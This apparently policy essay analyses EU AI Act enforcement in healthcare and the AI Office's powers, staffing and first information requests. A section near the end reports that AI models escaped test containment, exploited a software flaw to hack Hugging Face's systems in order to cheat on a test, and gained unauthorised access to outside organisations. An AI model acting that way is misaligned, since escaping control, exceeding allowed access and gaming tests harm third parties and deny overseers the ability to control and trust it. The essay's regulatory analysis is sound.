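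A more centralised system would give some of this work to an EU body. Few people can examine medical AI, and a single team could serve countries that would otherwise compete to hire them. Manufacturers would get one interpretation of the law and could not benefit from settling where enforcement is weakest. In his research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin describes the risk of uneven enforcement, which supports the case for centralisation.

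However, hospitals report incidents to national regulators, which already know the devices and their makers. A central AI supervisor would have to coordinate with 27 device regulators, so dual supervision would continue unless the EU also centralised medical device oversight. For medical AI, giving national authorities access to a shared pool of experts would bring much of the benefit of central supervision with less disruption.

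Either way, somebody would need to measure whether outcomes are equivalent, and Leal and colleagues do not explain how. Comparing numbers of fines or recalls would mislead, because countries have different numbers of manufacturers and products. A better test would give several authorities the same product files, with planted defects, and compare what each found.

The comparison would have to go defect by defect. Suppose authorities in Germany and Spain each find eight out of ten, and each misses two that the other found. Their scores match, but they agree on only six defects, and a manufacturer would get different answers on the other four. Agreement alone would not be enough, since two authorities could both miss the same five defects, which the organisers would notice because they planted them.

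### Why an approved tool may go unused

Leal and colleagues also make a recommendation about payment. Hospitals may not use a company's product even if it meets every requirement of the AI Act and the MDR. Without a reimbursement code, an official assessment of the product's value or a public purchasing scheme, a hospital may have neither the budget nor the legal basis to pay for it.

Germany has the most developed route. Under its DiGA scheme, statutory health insurance can pay provisionally for a digital health application for up to 12 months while the maker gathers more evidence. By December 2025 the scheme listed 58 applications and had paid out more than €380 million. France has a similar fast-track scheme, PECAN. Italy and Spain have no national equivalent, and their regions make many purchasing decisions, so a small company may have to persuade one region after another. Even in Germany,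 most AI tools for diagnosis and clinical decisions have no comparable route, because DiGA mainly covers therapies and remote monitoring.

Leal and colleagues want the Commission and member states to work towards harmonised reimbursement through coordination and guidance. They write in their executive summary that "Market access—not market authorisation—is the binding constraint on innovation", but in the main text they make the weaker claim that authorisation is not the only bottleneck. The weaker claim fits their evidence better, because they do not count how many approved AI tools go unused, and a product still waiting for assessment by a notified body cannot yet benefit from reimbursement.

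Reimbursement is mostly separate from the AI Act, which regulates the sale and use of AI systems, not who pays for them. Digital health products without AI face the same obstacle. National governments largely control health budgets, so amending the Act would not create a reimbursement code in Spain or Italy. The two issues are connected financially, because a company has less reason to pay for compliance if it doubts that anyone will buy its product.

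A health service can also be justified in refusing to pay for an approved product. Approval means that the product meets the legal requirements, but the health service also has to judge whether it helps patients enough to be worth the price. Germany has started to address this by tying at least 20% of the DiGA price to measured results from 2026. Harmonised evidence requirements would help small companies without obliging every country to buy the same tools.

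### Consulting the people affected

Leal and colleagues also want national and EU authorities to give developers, health workers, patients and civil society a formal role in decisions about implementation, including how to organise supervision, how to run conformity assessments and which problems to pursue first. They found that only some countries have built consultation into their plans, and they warn against "performative engagement".

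This could improve enforcement as well as legitimacy. In the pump example, patients who compare their readings might notice a problem with evening exercise before any agency does. But the recommendation leaves out how authorities should choose participants or respond to what they hear. Most patients' groups, unlike manufacturers, cannot pay staff to attend meetings, so an open invitation would tend to favour industry. Authorities could reduce this imbalance by paying patients' representatives for their time and publishing reasons when they reject advice.

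### Whether the same gaps exist outside health

Leal and colleagues predict that late support, fragmented institutions and weak enforcement capacity will recur in other high-risk fields. Evidence from four health systems cannot establish this, but some of the evidence extends beyond health. BNetzA, ACN and AESIA supervise AI in many sectors, so a shortage of staff or legal powers at any of them could also weaken oversight of recruitment software.

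Other problems are more specific to medicine, such as the queue for notified bodies and the need for a health insurer to agree to pay. Supervisors of recruitment software may instead struggle because they have no incident reports from a device regulator to draw on.

Enforcement could prove easier in finance than in health. Italy's decree leaves high-risk AI in banking, finance and insurance with the Bank of Italy and the regulators of securities and insurance, according to Studio Cataldi. Germany's draft law gave its financial regulator, BaFin, a similar role. These authorities already inspect the firms concerned, so they can examine AI systems as part of that work.

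A fair test would compare recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices in the same countries, checking whether the authority responsible for each field has legal powers, enough specialists and an agreed procedure for shared cases. If credit scoring did well where medical devices did badly, the cause would more likely be how countries supervise medical AI than a general weakness in the Act.

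## The AI Office's powers, staff and coordinating role

Leal and colleagues want member states to set up formal channels for sharing experience of applying the Act in health, such as working groups, shared collections of cases and joint pilot programmes. The AI Office and DG SANTE, the Commission's health department, would help coordinate these channels. The AI Board would add practical exchange between national officials to its existing work of coordinating the rules.

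Each of the four countries studied has got furthest on a different task, so each has experience to share with the others. Spain could show how it runs its sandbox, and Germany could explain how it pays for digital health products. Some of this experience is easier to apply elsewhere than the rest. An Italian official can adapt a Spanish technical guide within weeks, but Italy would need new legislation or funding to copy Germany's payment scheme. Countries will also have few real enforcement cases involving medical devices to share before August 2028.

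The Board has already started doing part of what they recommend. On 18 November 2026, national officials described their experience with sandboxes, AI literacy, market surveillance and banned practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board also decided to elect its chair for two-year terms, which could make it easier to keep a long project going. But the topics the Commission lists do not include medical devices or dual supervision.

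DG SANTE has an obvious partner for this work in the AI Office, where one of the six units covers AI in health and life science, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. National authorities can also seek help from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on the Act. The rules that set up the panel, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, require the AI Office to handle these requests promptly. The panel could supply some of the shared expertise that smaller countries lack. But the skills the Commission lists for panel members, such as evaluating general-purpose models and assessing cyber risks, would help a medicines agency more with software than with clinical questions.

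Leal and her co-authors do not assess the AI Office's staffing or the rules on general-purpose models. The evidence on both comes from the Commission, lawyers, journalists and campaigners.

### When the general-purpose rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change these dates.

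Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

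Suppose a company released one model in June 2025 and another in October 2025, and published no training-data summary for either. In December 2026 the Commission could pursue the company over the October model, but it could not pursue it over the June model until August 2027.

The extra time matters more for products that change slowly than for chatbots, whose developers often replace their models. A manufacturer that built medical software on the June model might not receive full information about it until August 2027, though that is still a year before the manufacturer's own high-risk duties begin.

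### From a question to a fine

The Commission has three ways to investigate and correct a provider's conduct, backed by fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence of increasing severity. They could apply, for example, if the AI Office suspects that a company has not properly tested whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Office can demand the company's test results, technical documents and other compliance records.
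2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, and can ask for the source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** If the tests reveal a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Office can require the company to add safeguards. In an extreme case it can require the company to restrict the model or take it off the market.
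4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% figure sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could still face up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access, without proving that the model was dangerous.

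A case can end well before that. The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it evaluates a model or orders measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. This can fix a problem faster than a long court case, provided the promises are specific enough to check.

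The Scientific Panel can also start the process by alerting the Commission to a systemic risk. If a simple majority of members approves the alert, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model and require measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which means the Article 55 duties apply.

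Signing the Code of Practice changes how closely the Commission looks at a provider, but not the provider's legal duties. Christoph explains that the Commission trusts signatories more, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail. When he wrote in May 2026, Meta was the best-known company that had not signed.

### How many people do this work

The AI Office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, according to the Commission's web page. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the total at more than 140. Of these, over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds,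 particularly in cybersecurity.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The two figures may count the same unit on different dates or in different ways, so they do not show that it shrank.

Pour Demain, a think tank, proposed that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The closer comparison is with the 36 to 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit, since many of the Office's 140 staff work on research funding, innovation or other policy. On that count, the Office would need about four times as many people. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because the lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit presumably do some of the supervising too.

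Outside experts add knowledge but few working hours. The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and a separate stakeholder forum on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most panel members work at universities. Christoph also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

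The Omnibus has given the AI Office more to supervise. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the Office now supervises the tool as well as the model. This makes sense because a fault in the tool may come from the model. A national authority remains responsible for the tool if the company buys the model from someone else. Christoph argued, when the change was still a proposal, that the extra systems would worsen the Office's shortage of resources.

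Organising the exchange between medicines agencies that Leal recommends would depend on the health unit and DG SANTE. More safety staff would not by themselves help, since a specialist in cyberattacks, for example, is probably not the right person for that work.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a marked change from the previous year's cooperative approach. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their Article 55 duties. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its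 testing.

Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

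If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can first send a second one, and can then fine the company if it still does not answer.

Two incidents in the summer made these questions more urgent. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

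Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), relying on Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from the two firms.

The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting that day. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

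The Office has so far used the first of its powers, but none of these accounts mentions a model evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as the first test of how far the Act reaches. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers them, because it exempts research and testing. Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

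The exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it was running a laboratory test and never intended the model to leave the laboratory. The Commission can reply that Hugging Face's systems were not part of any laboratory, and that if the model was already on the market, its provider had to manage its risks anyway.

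The Commission's argument is easier to make for a released model than for an unreleased one. If a court accepted the companies' view for unreleased models, the Office would be unable to act on an escape until the model went on sale, however many staff it had. Legislators would have to change the exemption to solve that.

### Too small and too slow?

Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". Uuk describes an open letter in which the civil society groups The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA call on EU leaders to ensure full use of the Office's powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power or test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. Leal used to work at The Future Society,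 but the letter sets out the organisations' position and cannot be attributed to her.

The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's compliance and clear up questions. It turns to formal powers if those talks do not settle its concerns. This approach makes sense because the rules are new and a provider may have misunderstood a requirement rather than ignored it. Information that companies volunteer also helps a small team decide where to look first. If the Commission fined a company on weak evidence and lost in court, later cases would be harder.

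The duties of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. Sending formal requests after three weeks was quick by comparison. Christoph points out, however, that the team enforcing the platform law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

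The criticism that the Office is slow therefore looks weak so far, at least for the first step, since four months without a fine is not long for an investigation of this kind. The concern that its team is too small is harder to answer, because checking a company's reply takes far more work than reading it. If a company says its models have escaped only once, the Office has to decide whether to believe it, which may mean examining logs, interviewing engineers and repeating tests on a model that only its developer fully understands. A team of about 40 might manage this for one or two companies but struggle with several at once, particularly if new models arrive before it has finished checking the old ones.

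### Leal's test applied to the AI Office

Leal and colleagues argue that applying the Act in health depends on both its rules and "the institutional and technical capacity" to apply them. The same reasoning holds for the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models, although they do not make that argument themselves.

The Office does well on many of the institutional questions. Its powers took effect on the date set in 2024, when some national authorities still lacked a legal basis for theirs. It also doesn't have to wait for a second regulator when it supervises a model, so the problem of dual supervision does not arise in the same way.

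The AI Office's independence is less clear, as is that of Italy's authorities. The Act's independence requirement for national authorities does not apply to the Commission, which also negotiates with other governments over technology. The Office must both promote and police AI in Europe, and a decision to withdraw a popular model could put those two tasks in direct conflict.

The Office's technical capacity is harder to judge. It has specialists, and the Scientific Panel was in place two months before the enforcement powers began, whereas the high-risk standards were late. But requests for information do not show whether the staff can test an advanced model well enough to check its developer's claims. A completed evaluation would be better evidence than the number of staff, especially if it found a risk that the provider had missed or left out.
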